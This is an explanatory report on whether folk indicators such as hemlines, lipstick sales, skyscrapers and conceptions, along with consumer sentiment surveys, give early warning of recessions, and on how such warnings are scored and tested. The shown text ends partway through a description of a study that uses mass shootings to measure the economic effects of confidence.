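# Public Opinion and Cultural Indicators as Early Warnings of Economic Stress: The Forecasting Record and Its Limits

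## What is being predicted and how a warning is scored

Public opinion and cultural indicators measure what people believe, feel and enjoy, and forecasters use them to try to detect economic or political trouble early. The most familiar come from household surveys, in which interviewers ask people how they expect their finances to change. Since the 1920s people have also looked for warnings in skirt lengths, popular song lyrics, newspaper language, search engine queries and the mood of social media posts. The idea is that people notice trouble early, when a shop has fewer customers or a relative loses a job, and that their unease shows in what they say and buy before the trouble appears in official statistics. Testing that idea requires an agreed list of crises and a fair way to score the warnings.

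### How a recession gets its date

In the United States, the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee, a group of academic economists, looks at jobs, household income, consumer spending, sales and industrial production, with no fixed weights. It names a peak month and a trough month, and the recession runs from the month after the peak to the trough. A short decline can count if it is deep enough. The 2020 recession lasted two months, and the committee counted it because the fall was so steep and so widespread.

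Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), but it matches the NBER's list poorly. Rudebusch and Williams (2007), in *Forecasting Recessions*, applied the rule to GDP figures published about three months after each quarter. It identified only 10 of the NBER's 21 recession quarters and missed the 1980 and 2001 recessions entirely. Counting any single quarter of decline worked better, identifying 14 of the 21 but wrongly flagging five quarters outside recessions.

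The NBER's dates are careful, and they come late. The committee, which dates from 1978, waits until it has no doubt about a turning point, and it has never had to change a date it announced. The price is a delay of about seven months on average between a peak and its announcement. The peak of December 2007 became official on 1 December 2008, a year into the worst downturn in decades. Announcements of the 1990 and 2020 peaks came after those recessions had already ended. Jordà (2010), an economist writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, points out that the committee's job is to classify the historical record, and that early warning was never part of it. Governments, firms and households have to decide things in the meantime, which is why people want faster signals. (Political upheaval has no such official calendar at all, so researchers who try to predict it must choose their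 own list of events.)

### Moving early and adding something

A coincident indicator turns with the economy, a leading indicator turns before it and a lagging indicator turns after it. The same series can lead at one turn and lag at another. The US unemployment rate led the business-cycle peak of December 2007, rising from a low of 4.4% that May to 5.0% by then. It lagged the trough of March 1991, after which it kept rising for another 15 months.

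A chart on which two lines rise and fall together isn't enough to show that one leads the other, though enthusiasts for a new indicator often treat it as if it were. An indicator that only moves with the economy may still be useful if it comes out months before the NBER's announcement, but it measures current conditions and doesn't forecast them.

Even a true leading indicator may be useless to someone who already follows the ordinary statistics. Suppose a survey of public mood falls every time share prices fall. If share prices lead the economy, so will the survey, but an investor who watches share prices will learn nothing from it. To test whether an indicator adds anything, a forecaster can build a forecast from the ordinary statistics, add the indicator, and see whether the forecast improves. Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026), in *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?*, ran this comparison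 for US recessions using what economists call hard and soft data. Hard data are recorded quantities and prices, such as output, jobs, inflation, interest rates and share prices. Soft data are measures of belief, mood and narrative, such as survey answers and the tone of news. Nearly all opinion and cultural indicators are soft data.

### One invented indicator, scored

A hypothetical indicator has a record of 600 months, or fifty years. Sixty of those months were followed by a recession within six months, and the other 540 were not. The indicator gave a warning in 80% of the 60 months and in 20% of the 540.

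That makes 48 hits, 12 misses and 108 false alarms. The indicator's recall is the share of pre-recession months that drew a warning, here 80%. Its precision is the share of warnings that a recession followed, here 48 out of 156, or 31%. So more than two-thirds of its warnings are false alarms, even though it catches 80% of pre-recession months.

The cause is the base rate, meaning how often the event happens whatever the indicator does. Here it is 10%. Quiet months outnumber pre-recession months nine to one, and a fifth of a large number swamps four fifths of a small one. As a formula:

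precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, precision is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. In a country where only 5% of months precede a recession, an indicator with the same hit and false-alarm rates would have a precision of 17%. If 40% of months preceded one, its precision would be 73%.

A precision of 31% is still useful, because a warning raises the chance of a recession from 10% to 31%, and the chance in a month without a warning is under 3%. Accuracy, the usual term for the share of months called correctly, does not reflect this. The indicator was right in 480 of 600 months, or 80%, while a forecaster who never warned would have been right in 540, or 90%. Jordà makes the same point with real figures. Recessions have filled about 16% of months since the Second World War, so calling every month an expansion is correct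 84% of the time.

Real indicators behave much like the invented one. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, scored the daily gap between ten-year and three-month US government interest rates from 1962 to 2021 as a signal that a recession would start within twelve months. At one reasonable setting, its recall was 92%, its false-alarm rate 25% and its precision 36%. An advocate could say that the signal gave false warnings on 25% of quiet days, while a critic could say that 64% of its warnings were false.

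### Where to set the alarm

Most indicators are numbers on a scale, and somebody has to choose the level that counts as a warning. Suppose the invented indicator runs from 0 to 100, and the warnings above came from a middling threshold. A stricter threshold and a looser one might give this:

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
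| Strict | 30 | 30 | 27 | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Middling | 48 | 12 | 108 | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Loose | 57 | 3 | 270 | 95% | 50% | 17% |

Nothing about the indicator has changed between the rows. Fewer misses simply cost more false alarms.

The best row depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the indicator is barely worth using, because the strict threshold makes 57 mistakes and the middling one 120, while never warning makes 60. If a miss is ten times as bad, the middling threshold is clearly best. Counting each miss as ten false alarms gives it a total of 228, against 327 for the strict threshold, 300 for the loose one and 600 for never warning. Jordà compares the choice to a doctor's decision about when a blood test justifies a biopsy. The same reading can justify a biopsy for a younger man but not for an older one, who tolerates the procedure less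 well and has less to lose from an undiagnosed tumour. Similarly, a central bank and a shopper considering a new car should not expect to use the same threshold.

Researchers who want to score an indicator with one number, without choosing a threshold, usually report the AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. For the three thresholds in the table, joined by straight lines to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners, the area is 0.86. This means that if one pre-recession month and one quiet month are picked at random, there is an 86% chance that the indicator was higher in the pre-recession month. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

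The indicator whose warnings were mostly false still has an AUC of 0.86, because the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. If recessions were half as common, precision would fall sharply but the AUC would not change. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues explain that the AUC is based on false alarms as a share of quiet months, which are so numerous that even many false alarms make up a small share. They put more weight on measures built from precision and recall, including the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores only the base rate. Across six historical periods, Lahiri and Yang's interest-rate gap had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.91 but scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the precision-recall version. A high AUC alone is therefore weak evidence that warnings of a rare event are reliable.

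### Testing without hindsight

All of these scores depend on which months the researcher uses. In an in-sample test, the researcher fits the indicator to a stretch of history and scores it on the same stretch. This is the easiest test to pass because the outcomes were already used in the fitting, and with so few recessions, a flexible model can fit the quirks of each one.

An out-of-sample test scores the indicator on periods that played no part in choosing or fitting it. The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* shows the usual procedure. Its economists measured the tone of the Beige Book, a report that the Federal Reserve publishes eight times a year from conversations with local businesses. They fitted a model on reports from 1970 to 1984 and used it to estimate the chance of recession in January 1985. They then added each new report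 to the data, refitted the model and made the next estimate, continuing to 2025. The best version reached an AUC of 0.96 for the current month. It has produced three main false alarms since the end of 2021, so a good out-of-sample record does not guarantee reliable warnings.

A real-time test is stricter still. At each date, the forecaster may use only the figures published by then, in the form they had at the time. This matters because hard data come out late and then change. The first estimate of a month's jobs or output rests on partial returns, and later revisions fill in the rest. A researcher who "forecasts" the 2008 recession from today's version of the 2007 statistics is using information that nobody had in 2007. When Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues forecast recessions up to twelve months ahead from hard data alone, their model scored 0.32 on the precision-recall area with the figures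 available at the time, and 0.54 with the latest revised ones.

Surveys and news have an advantage here because they come out quickly, but hindsight can still bias the results. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues note that the newspaper articles and Beige Books behind their text measures existed at the time, but economists built the indices from them years later. Anyone who designs an index after a crisis knows what sort of thing it should have picked up. This kind of look-ahead bias is the hardest to remove from cultural indicators, because researchers usually choose what to measure after the event.

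### The rival to beat

A useful warning arrives in time to act on, comes true more often than the base rate, and improves on simple forecasts that anyone can look up for free. For US recessions, the standard comparison is the yield curve, measured as the interest rate on long-term government debt minus the rate on short-term debt. Lenders normally want a higher rate for tying up their money longer, so the gap is usually positive. When it turns negative and the curve "inverts", a recession has often followed. One explanation is that investors who expect a slump also expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates, which pulls long-term rates down in advance. *Why the Treasury yield curve is important* (Phillips, 2026) describes another explanation, that banks borrow short-term and lend long-term, so an inverted curve removes their profit on new loans and credit becomes scarce.

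The yield curve has a strong record of predicting recessions. Phillips counts eight recessions from 1969 to 2020. The three-month interest rate rose above the ten-year rate before each one, and no such inversion occurred without a recession. A pandemic caused the 2020 recession, however, so it is hard to count that one as a successful forecast. Rudebusch and Williams compared a basic yield-curve model, run in real time, with the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The model was significantly more accurate three and four quarters ahead, even in the years after economists had widely publicized the yield curve's usefulness. Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions in the United States*, extended the comparison to the end of 2023 and found that the yield curve still did relatively well at the longer horizons.

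The yield curve inverted in November 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years, but no recession came. The curve's record over earlier decades also turned out to be sensitive to this single episode. In *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, Chinn (2026) fitted a simple model to data from 1960 to 2018 and counted any probability above 33% as a warning. The model caught every recession in that period. When he refitted it on data up to 2026, the same rule missed the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and it still gave the false alarm for 2024.

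Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that Chinn and his co-author Laurent Ferrara can remove the model's false alarm by adding the debt service ratio, the share of income spent on interest and debt repayment. This works even when they fit the model only to data from before 2020. That is better than a purely after-the-fact fix, particularly because Claudio Borio and colleagues had pointed to the ratio in 2020. But Chinn and Ferrara chose it knowing which recession had failed to appear, so the next downturn will be its first clean test.

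Even the plain model's probabilities are imprecise. *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, put the chance of a recession starting within a year at 51% in April 2025, with a 68% confidence interval from 39% to 64%.

The yield curve is a good but beatable benchmark, and it is weak at short horizons. Rudebusch and Williams found it of little use less than three quarters ahead, where its forecasts were no better than those of professional forecasters. If public mood adds anything to the ordinary statistics, it is most likely to do so in those last few months before a recession.

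## Skirts, lipstick and skyscrapers, from the 1920s

The hemline index is the oldest folk indicator still in circulation. According to the index, skirts get shorter when the economy or the stock market is doing well and longer when it is doing badly, so longer skirts are a warning sign. Journalists usually credit it to George Taylor, an American economist, and date it to 1926. The Week's *Hemlines, diamond-encrusted bras, and other dubious yet stylish economic indicators* gives the standard explanation that women wore shorter skirts in the boom years of the 1920s to show off expensive silk stockings, and covered their legs when they couldn't afford the stockings.

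### Where the hemline rule came from

Taylor's 1929 book, *Significant Post-War Changes in the Full-Fashioned Hosiery Industry*, is about stockings. Its chapters cover production trends, management problems and the productivity of knitting machines, and none is about skirts or forecasting. A wage study of the period, *Hours and earnings of men and women in the hosiery industry*, cites it for the rise of about 81% in production of full-fashioned stockings (the kind knitted to the shape of the leg) from 1925 to 1928.

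Short skirts were an obvious reason for that growth, and people in the trade said so. In January 1928 the Press Association's *Fashions and Trade* reported a speech in Bradford in which Sir Edwin Stockton told the Textile Institute that the vogue for short skirts had created a big demand for silk stockings. His claim is about the effect of skirts on one industry and doesn't help predict a recession.

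Celia Stall-Meadows, who writes fashion textbooks, reports that neither she nor a librarian at the Wharton School, where Taylor had worked, could find a source for the attribution. She also rules out the other usual candidate, Paul Nystrom, because his *Economics of Fashion* appeared in 1928, before the crash, when skirts had been above floor length for less than twenty years and there was little to build a theory on. The failed search doesn't prove that Taylor never made the remark, but it is odd that so many articles repeat the story and none can be traced back to a text.

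The idea was familiar by June 1946, when the newspaper column *Skirt economics* (Love, 1946) compared skirts with business conditions year by year. Love noted that skirts were shorter in the depression of 1921 than in the boom before it. They began to lengthen late in 1922, when the depression was about over, and by 1924, "a pretty good year", they were within a few inches of the shoes. The short skirts of 1921 are a problem for the rule. The long skirts of 1924 are weaker evidence against it than Love thought, because the NBER dates a recession from May 1923 to July 1924. Whether skirt lengths fit the rule therefore depends partly on which list of recessions is used.

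### Which moved first, skirts or the economy?

In an early statistical test, a master's thesis titled *The Relationship Between Fluctuations in Hemlines and Stock Market Averages*, Mabry (1971) measured skirts in the illustrations of four American magazines from 1921 to 1971 and compared them with the Dow Jones average. The two were positively related. But skirts got shorter and share prices rose over those fifty years, and any two series with long trends will correlate even if they are unrelated. Mabry didn't remove the trends or test whether skirts moved first.

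Almost forty years later, Van Baardwijk and Franses (2010) ran a better test in *The hemline and the economy*. They scored each month's dresses in the French fashion magazine *L'Officiel* from 1921 to 2009 on a scale from 1 (mini) to 5 (floor length). They then averaged the scores by year and compared them with the share of each year that the US economy spent in recession, as dated by the NBER.

To establish whether skirts or the economy moved first, they began by modelling each year's skirt length from the previous year's length, a long-run trend and one year's recession score. They tried nine versions, taking the recession score from four years before the skirts to four years after them. Skirt length best matched the recession score from three years earlier, whereas it should have best matched a later score if skirts led the economy. A full year of recession was associated with skirts 0.58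 of a step longer three years later, with a standard error of 0.20.

They then reversed the test, using skirt length to predict whether the economy was in recession, and found no relationship, either in the same period or with a delay. They gave no figures for this test, which would matter most to a forecaster.

The three-year lag is somewhat suspect because it was the best of nine, and picking the best of several settings on the same historical data makes a pattern look stronger than it is. The whole model, including the trend, explained only 31% of the variation in skirt length. Kim and Ahn (2015), in *Impact of Macro-economic Factors on the Hemline Cycles*, also pointed out that it is strange to explain French skirts with American recessions. They measured 1,300 outfits from the US edition of *Vogue* between 1950 and 2014 and found that skirts lengthened one year after a recession, with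 no significant link to GDP. The two studies disagree about the delay, but in both, skirt lengths change after the economy does.

Van Baardwijk and Franses are among the few people in this field who have published a forecast before the outcome was known. In June 2010, when skirts were short, they forecast ankle-length ones for 2011 and 2012. In *Hemlines and the Economy* (2012), they reported that hems were falling to the ankle. This was one episode, and they assessed the forecast themselves.

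A lag of this kind may also explain why the original rule feels right. Recessions since the Second World War have come about every six years on average, according to *Is all this talk of recession indicators a sign a recession is coming?*, a 2025 Michigan Public article by a writer for NPR's Planet Money. Skirts that lengthen three years after one recession therefore lengthen, on average, three years before the next. Someone who had forgotten the first recession could easily mistake the longer skirts for a warning of the second.

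### Lipstick and other small purchases

Leonard Lauder, then chairman of the cosmetics company Estée Lauder, came up with the lipstick index during the 2001 recession. The idea is that lipstick sales rise when the economy declines, because women give up expensive purchases and treat themselves to lipstick instead. In Marketplace's *How accurate are recession indicators based on culture?*, Lorynn Divita, who teaches apparel design at Baylor University, describes it as a vivid case of what economists call substitution, or switching to a cheaper alternative.

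The sales record since then is mixed. Marketplace lists the lipstick index among the indicators that still hold, but also reports that it failed in the pandemic, when people wore masks and bought mascara or nail polish instead. Divita thinks the principle survived. That may be true of shoppers, but it doesn't make the index a useful warning. If any small luxury counts, some product will always have sold well, and nobody will know which one to watch until afterwards.

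There is decent evidence that the behaviour behind the lipstick index is real. *Boosting Beauty in an Economic Decline* (Hill, Rodeheffer and colleagues, 2012) combined historical spending data with experiments that reminded people of recession. The reminders lowered the desire for most products, such as electronics and household goods, but raised women's desire for products that would make them more attractive to a partner. The psychologists traced this to a stronger wish to attract partners with money. Other explanations are possible, but an experiment can at least separate the effect of recession news from everything else that changes in a downturn.

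In the experiments, however, the desire for beauty products followed the reminder, so it was a response to bad news rather than a forecast of it. If lipstick sells because women have been reading about a recession, forecasters would do better to follow the news directly. Lauder was also describing something that was already happening, since the 2001 recession ran from March to November. Neither his remark nor the experiments show whether lipstick sales rise before a recession.

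Most of the other shopping indicators also describe what happens once a recession is under way. Michigan Public mentions frozen pizza, which sells better during recessions, and cardboard boxes, whose makers' operating revenues fell by more than half during the 2008 recession. Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had a slightly better idea, which was to watch sales of men's underwear. Almost nobody sees it, so it is one of the first things a man can put off buying. Sales would therefore fall near the start of a downturn, but the article gives no sales figures to check this.

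### Record-breaking towers

In 1999 the economist Andrew Lawrence proposed the Skyscraper Index, a timeline on which the world's tallest buildings tended to open around the time of a financial crisis (Barr, 2017). Examples include New York in 1930, Chicago in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1997 and Dubai in 2010. The suggested explanation is that easy money in a boom funds projects that make no commercial sense, and the tallest tower is the most visible of them. Because a tower takes years to build, it usually opens around the time of the crash.

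Barr, Mizrach and Mundra (2014), in *Skyscraper Height and the Business Cycle*, tested this in two ways. They first compared the announcement and opening dates of the 14 buildings that had broken the height record since 1890 with the turning points of the US economy. Developers announced ten of the 14 during expansions, but the announcements came anywhere from 41 months before the nearest peak to 45 months after it, so an investor who sold shares on the news could have been years early or late.

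Seven of the 14 record-breakers opened during a downturn, but this supports Lawrence less than it seems to. All seven had opened by 1931, and three of them (40 Wall Street, the Chrysler Building and the Empire State Building) opened within about a year of each other during the same downturn, the Great Depression. None of the five record-breakers since then opened in a US recession.

Lawrence's supporters could fairly object to the use of American dates for Asian buildings. The Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur count against the index here because they officially opened in 1999, in the middle of a US expansion. But their first tenants moved in from January 1997, a few months before the Asian financial crisis began, which makes the towers one of Lawrence's best cases. However, his examples omit Taipei 101, which took the height record when it opened in December 2004, three years before the next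 US peak.

The second test used every year, including those without a record-breaking building. Barr and colleagues compared the tallest building completed each year in 14 US cities from 1885 to 2009 with GDP per person over the same period. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding the past values of one series improves a forecast of another based on its own past. Despite its name, the test measures prediction and is weak evidence about causes. Past heights did not improve the forecast of GDP (p = 0.67, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about two times in three). Past GDP did improve the forecast of height (p = 0.01).

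The results for Canada and China were similar. Hong Kong's were more borderline, with p-values of 0.07 for height predicting GDP and 0.04 for GDP predicting height.

An annual test could miss an effect limited to a few exceptionally tall buildings, so the table of record-breakers matters too. Together, the test and the table make a reasonable case against the index. Barr and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for why towers so often seem to open in bad times. Developers plan taller buildings when incomes are rising, and construction takes a couple of years, so even sensible projects begun late in a boom will open after the peak.

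### Conceptions

The best candidate in this group is the number of conceptions. In *Is Fertility a Leading Economic Indicator?*, Buckles, Hungerman and Lugauer (2018) used the certificates of 109 million US births to work out the month of conception from the month of birth and the length of the pregnancy. They compared conceptions in each quarter from 1988 to 2015 with those in the same quarter a year earlier, because conceptions vary with the seasons.

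The growth rate of conceptions began to fall several quarters before each of the three recessions in that period, which began in 1990, 2001 and 2007. By mid-2007 there were fewer conceptions than a year earlier. The recession didn't begin until December, and a poll that month still found many chief executives optimistic. By the end of the 2007 recession there were about 100,000 fewer births per quarter than at the start, a drop of roughly 10%.

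The suggested explanation is that couples who feel uneasy about the next few years put off having a child because it is such a large commitment. Buckles and colleagues think that whatever caused these downturns affected family decisions before it affected most of the economy. They don't think couples foresee recessions.

They also checked whether something other than a fall in conceptions explained the drop in births. Abortions rose by about 3,000 between 2007 and 2008, while births fell by nearly 70,000, and miscarriage records from New York State showed no meaningful increase. Conceptions also turned down at about the same time as, or earlier than, consumer confidence, purchases of durable goods and house prices, which are stronger benchmarks than almost any other folk indicator has been tested against.

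The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers few recessions. When Buckles and colleagues extended the series back to 1968, they found no striking early fall before the recessions from then to 1988. The older data are poorer, and the spread of contraception and women's employment may have changed how families plan, so the pattern could be real but new. The published version of *Is Fertility a Leading Economic Indicator?* calls it "newly emerging" and also reports it in many European countries. But Europe's recessions often have the same causes as America's, so the extra countries add less evidence than their number suggests.

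The statistical tests give weaker support than the graphs. Over the whole period, standard Granger tests did not show at the 10% level that past conceptions helped predict GDP. The evidence became strong when the economists used only the first four quarters of each recession, which left 12 data points. A forecaster can't do that, because it requires knowing when the recessions began.

The number of false alarms also depends on how they are defined. Buckles and colleagues saw no large drops in conceptions away from recessions. But conceptions kept falling after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09 ended, and their growth was still mostly negative in 2011 and 2012. Anyone who treated falling conceptions as a warning would have expected a new recession early in an expansion that lasted until 2020. US births then fell every year from 2015 to 2019, and a pandemic caused the recession that followed.

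The count is also late, because it is based on births, which come about nine months after conception, and the records take longer still. The mid-2007 fall in conceptions would have shown up in the spring of 2008 at the earliest, after the recession had begun but well before the NBER announced it.

Buckles and colleagues looked for a faster measure of conceptions in shop-scanner data from 2006 to 2012. Sales of ovulation tests followed conceptions fairly closely. An automatic method selected tampons and vitamins instead, which together accounted for about half of the variation in conceptions. Tampon sales fell when conceptions fell, although fewer pregnancies should mean more tampon sales. With 24 quarters of data and one recession, a method like this can easily pick up a pattern unrelated to pregnancy.

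### The jokes of 2025

In the spring of 2025, "recession indicator" became a running joke on TikTok and X. Marketplace's examples include people wearing office clothes everywhere and the delivery company DoorDash letting customers pay for food in instalments. One TikTok user said to watch for a bar putting out little dishes of wasabi peas. Others pointed to the return of loud dance music, or "recession pop".

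More seriously, Madé Lapuerta, a technology strategist at JPMorgan who runs the social media account Data, But Make It Fashion, pointed to a sudden rise in the popularity of maxi skirts and lipstick in the United States as a sign of an approaching recession. Share prices were falling at the time, and President Trump's trade policy had made investors nervous. When critics called her analysis sexist, she replied that it showed the importance of industries in which women dominate. In Erasmus School of Economics' *Philip Hans Franses’ research refutes fashion predictions about recession* (2025), Franses responded that the hemline index is "an urban legend". His 2010 paper was less blunt and found that the legend held, but with a three-year delay.

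The maxi skirts of 2025 don't fit the delayed version either. If skirts lengthen three years after a recession, a recession should have occurred in about 2022, or in 2024 on Kim and Ahn's one-year lag, but there wasn't one in either year.

No recession followed, either. By December 2026 the NBER had announced none since 2020, and even with its usual delay it would very probably have dated a downturn that began within a year of the jokes. Over that year, the skirts and the lipstick were a false alarm. In August 2026 the Harvard Gazette (2026) was still running an interview about whether a recession was on the way. One will come eventually, but it won't vindicate the maxi skirts, because any recession warning with no time limit will eventually be followed by one.

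Some of the worry in 2025 came from the time since the last recession. Michigan Public pointed out that it had been about five years, against an average gap of six. The Harvard Gazette's interviewee treats the belief behind this worry as testable. If booms build up errors that a bust must correct, an expansion should become more likely to end as it gets older. The average is a poor guide in any case, since the gap was only a year between the US recessions of 1980 and 1981 but ten years between those of 1990–91 and 2001.

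Michigan Public recalls John Maynard Keynes's argument that "animal spirits", people's feelings about the economy, drive spending and investment, so enough gloom could bring on the recession that people fear. If he was right, a wave of gloomy jokes might be informative even when the wasabi peas are not. But as Marketplace noted at the time, consumer sentiment and confidence were already falling when the jokes spread, so anyone who followed the monthly surveys already knew about the decline.

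## Household surveys as forecasts, from 1946

The monthly confidence surveys, whose readings were already falling when the jokes of 2025 spread, grew out of work that George Katona began at the University of Michigan after the Second World War. Katona was a Hungarian-born psychologist who also worked on economics. Unlike most folk indicators, his surveys were based on a theory of why they should predict anything. He argued that a household's spending depends on its willingness as well as its ability to buy. Income, savings and credit determine ability, and ordinary statistics record them fairly well. Willingness depends on how people feel about their prospects, and Katona thought researchers had to ask them about that.

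### Katona's case for asking

Logemann's *Measuring and Managing Expectations* traces the idea to Germany in the 1920s. Katona took a doctorate in psychology at Göttingen, then worked for a bank in Frankfurt. The hyperinflation of 1923 persuaded him that economic events and collective psychology were closely connected. He emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power in 1933. During the Second World War he interviewed retailers about price controls, then joined a government unit that surveyed households about saving and spending. When the war ended, he and many of his colleagues moved to Michigan's new Survey Research Center and took the surveys with them. In 1946 he published an article in the *American Economic Review* urging economists to study how experience shapes expectations.

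Katona thought willingness to buy mattered more as households grew richer. A family has to buy food every week whatever its mood, but it can drive the old car for another year. If enough families decide to wait, car sales fall even though incomes haven't changed. A forecaster who looks only at income will miss the fall until it shows up in the sales figures. If Katona was right, sentiment should be most useful for predicting sales of cars, furniture and houses, and least useful for groceries.

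Logemann shows that Katona believed lasting prosperity required optimistic consumers, and hoped his surveys would foster optimism as well as measure it. This is a reason to prefer tests by people with less stake in the result, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

### From answers to an index

The Michigan researchers first published their Index of Consumer Sentiment in 1952. It combines five questions, which ask in substance:

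- whether the family is better or worse off financially than a year ago;
- whether it expects to be better or worse off a year from now;
- whether business conditions in the country will be good or bad over the next twelve months;
- whether the next five years are more likely to bring continuous good times or periods of widespread unemployment or depression;
- whether now is a good or bad time to buy major household items such as furniture or a refrigerator.

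The three questions about the future also form a separate Index of Consumer Expectations, which forecasters often prefer.

Each answer counts as positive, neutral or negative. The score for a question is 100 plus the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. If 35% of people expect to be better off, 20% expect to be worse off and the rest expect no change, the score is 115. The index is the total of the five scores as a percentage of their total in 1966, the base year. If the total was 675 in 1966 and is 500 today, the index is 74. A reading of 100 therefore means that people are as cheerful as they were in 1966, not that optimism and pessimism are in balance.

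The method ignores the strength of people's feelings. Somebody who expects a slightly tighter year counts exactly as much as somebody who expects to lose the house. The sample is also fairly small, at about 500 people a month for most of the survey's history. With the answers in the example above, the margin of error on a single question would be about six points either way, so a small monthly change may be chance. (Researchers later hoped that Twitter posts could replace surveys partly because posts are cheap and plentiful.)

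In 1967 the Conference Board, a business research group, started a rival index, the Consumer Confidence Index. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Measures of Consumer Confidence*, the Conference Board mailed its survey to 5,000 households, and about 3,500 typically replied. Like Michigan's index, it used two questions about the present and three about the future. Its base year is 1985, so its level can't be compared directly with Michigan's.

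In 1955 a committee appointed by the Federal Reserve doubted that the Michigan index was useful for prediction, and several economists repeated the warning in the 1960s. The index also had a seasonal pattern, with highs in April and lows in October. *Consumer Confidence Measurement and Meaning* cites more recent critics who object to the questions and the answer categories. Respondents may understand "good times" differently, and the question doesn't define the phrase. Katona maintained that his index had forecast the recessions of the early 1970s better than other indicators. The US Commerce Department added the Michigan index to its composite index of leading indicators.

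Lagerborg, Pappa and Ravn (2021), in *Sentimental Business Cycles*, note that the expectations index tends to peak late in an expansion, though not always, and to reach its low just before a recovery. A leading indicator should behave this way, but the index's month-by-month relationship with the economy is much looser. After removing long-run trends, they found a correlation of 0.33 with industrial production and −0.28 with unemployment.

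### Three reasons why sentiment might lead

Sentiment could move before the economy because households know things that statisticians don't know yet. Call this the local-knowledge explanation.

Katona and Keynes both gave the mood explanation. On this view, a fall in confidence is one of the causes of a recession, and it can happen without an earlier change in the economy itself.

The third possibility is that survey answers only reflect news that is already public. Sentiment would still fall before a recession, but it would not help a forecaster who already follows the published data.

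In principle, two tests can separate these explanations. One compares forecasts made with and without sentiment data. The other uses an event that changes people's mood for reasons unrelated to the economy, and checks whether spending and jobs change afterwards.

| Explanation | Does sentiment improve a forecast built from published data? | Does the economy react to a change in mood with no economic cause? |
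|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Yes | No |
| Mood | Yes, unless published data already explain the mood | Yes |
| Known news | No | No |

The explanations can all be partly true. The survey would be useful to forecasters whether it reflects local knowledge or mood, but the difference matters to central bankers, because if gloom causes recessions, they might be able to prevent one by reassuring the public.

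Households don't seem to be especially good at forecasting the economy, which somewhat weakens the argument from local knowledge. *Consumer Sentiment* (2001), an analysis of the individual answers behind the Michigan index, found that expectations were biased even over almost twenty years. For example, people underestimated how far inflation would fall in the early 1980s. *Talking Ourselves into a Recession* (Sablik, 2019) describes work by Anmol Bhandari, Jaroslav Borovička and Paul Ho, who found that households consistently overestimate future unemployment and inflation, and do so even more in recessions. A forecaster could subtract a constant bias, but one that grows in recessions is harder to deal with, although it might itself serve as a signal.

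Sablik reports the economist Kristoffer Nimark's argument that people know their own line of work but rely on the news for everything else, and that reporters concentrate on whatever is most dramatic. Nimark and his co-authors found that about three-quarters of economic news coverage in 2009 was about the car industry and finance, the two industries in the worst trouble. Someone in a fairly healthy business could reasonably have concluded that everything else was collapsing. Sentiment can therefore end up too low even when the news is accurate and households are rational.

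Several economists have tried to determine whether confidence reflects mood or information about the future by tracking the economy after an unexpected change in confidence. A change in mood alone should have small or temporary effects, but if people had picked up real information, the economy should go on to change in a lasting way. Robert Barsky and Eric Sims concluded in 2012 that confidence mostly reflects news about the future. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with data for individual US states that covered the Great Recession and reached largely the same conclusion, though they found a somewhat larger role for mood.

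The European evidence is similar, but confidence there seems to carry a different kind of news. García-Rodríguez and Pinilla-Torremocha (2026) used surveys of firms and households in 22 countries, and found that unexpected changes in confidence mainly signal future forces that affect unemployment and are unrelated to technology. They found much less evidence that confidence anticipates productivity. This helps the case for surveys as an early warning, because people usually want warning of unemployment. But it doesn't settle whether pessimism helped cause the unemployment.

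All of these studies have to infer mood from the part of confidence that a statistical model fails to explain. They needed something that lowered people's mood but affected the economy in no other way.

### Elections and mass shootings

Elections are one possible way to test whether sentiment affects the economy. Sablik describes a 2019 article in which Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel reasoned that voters who backed the winner of a presidential election would feel better about the future than those who backed the loser. They used the party of each state's members of Congress to estimate which states had more of the winner's supporters, and found that economic activity rose in those states. A study of Australian voters found something similar for large purchases such as cars. But a president may also favour the states that supported him, so the US result could reflect policy as well as mood.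 According to Lagerborg and colleagues, a 2015 study by Atif Mian and co-authors found that changes in sentiment about government policy had only limited effects on household spending.

Lagerborg and colleagues used mass shootings to study how confidence affects the economy. They counted deaths in US shootings that killed at least seven people in a public place, leaving out gang violence and ordinary crimes such as robbery. Between January 1965 and November 2018 there were 42 of these shootings, with 581 deaths. They get heavy news coverage and frighten people far from the scene, but the state of the economy doesn't seem to cause them. If confidence falls after a shooting and the economy then weakens, the fall in confidence is a plausible reason.

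Their main analysis covers 21 shootings and stops in August 2007. They first built a model of seven monthly series: the expectations index, unemployment, industrial production, consumer prices, the short-term interest rate, share prices and a measure of economic uncertainty. The model predicts each series from the previous 18 months of all seven, and the surprise is the difference between the actual value and the prediction. They then used the shooting deaths to isolate the part of the surprise in the expectations index that shootings could account for. Finally, they measured how the other six series moved with that part and used the model to trace the effects over the following months.

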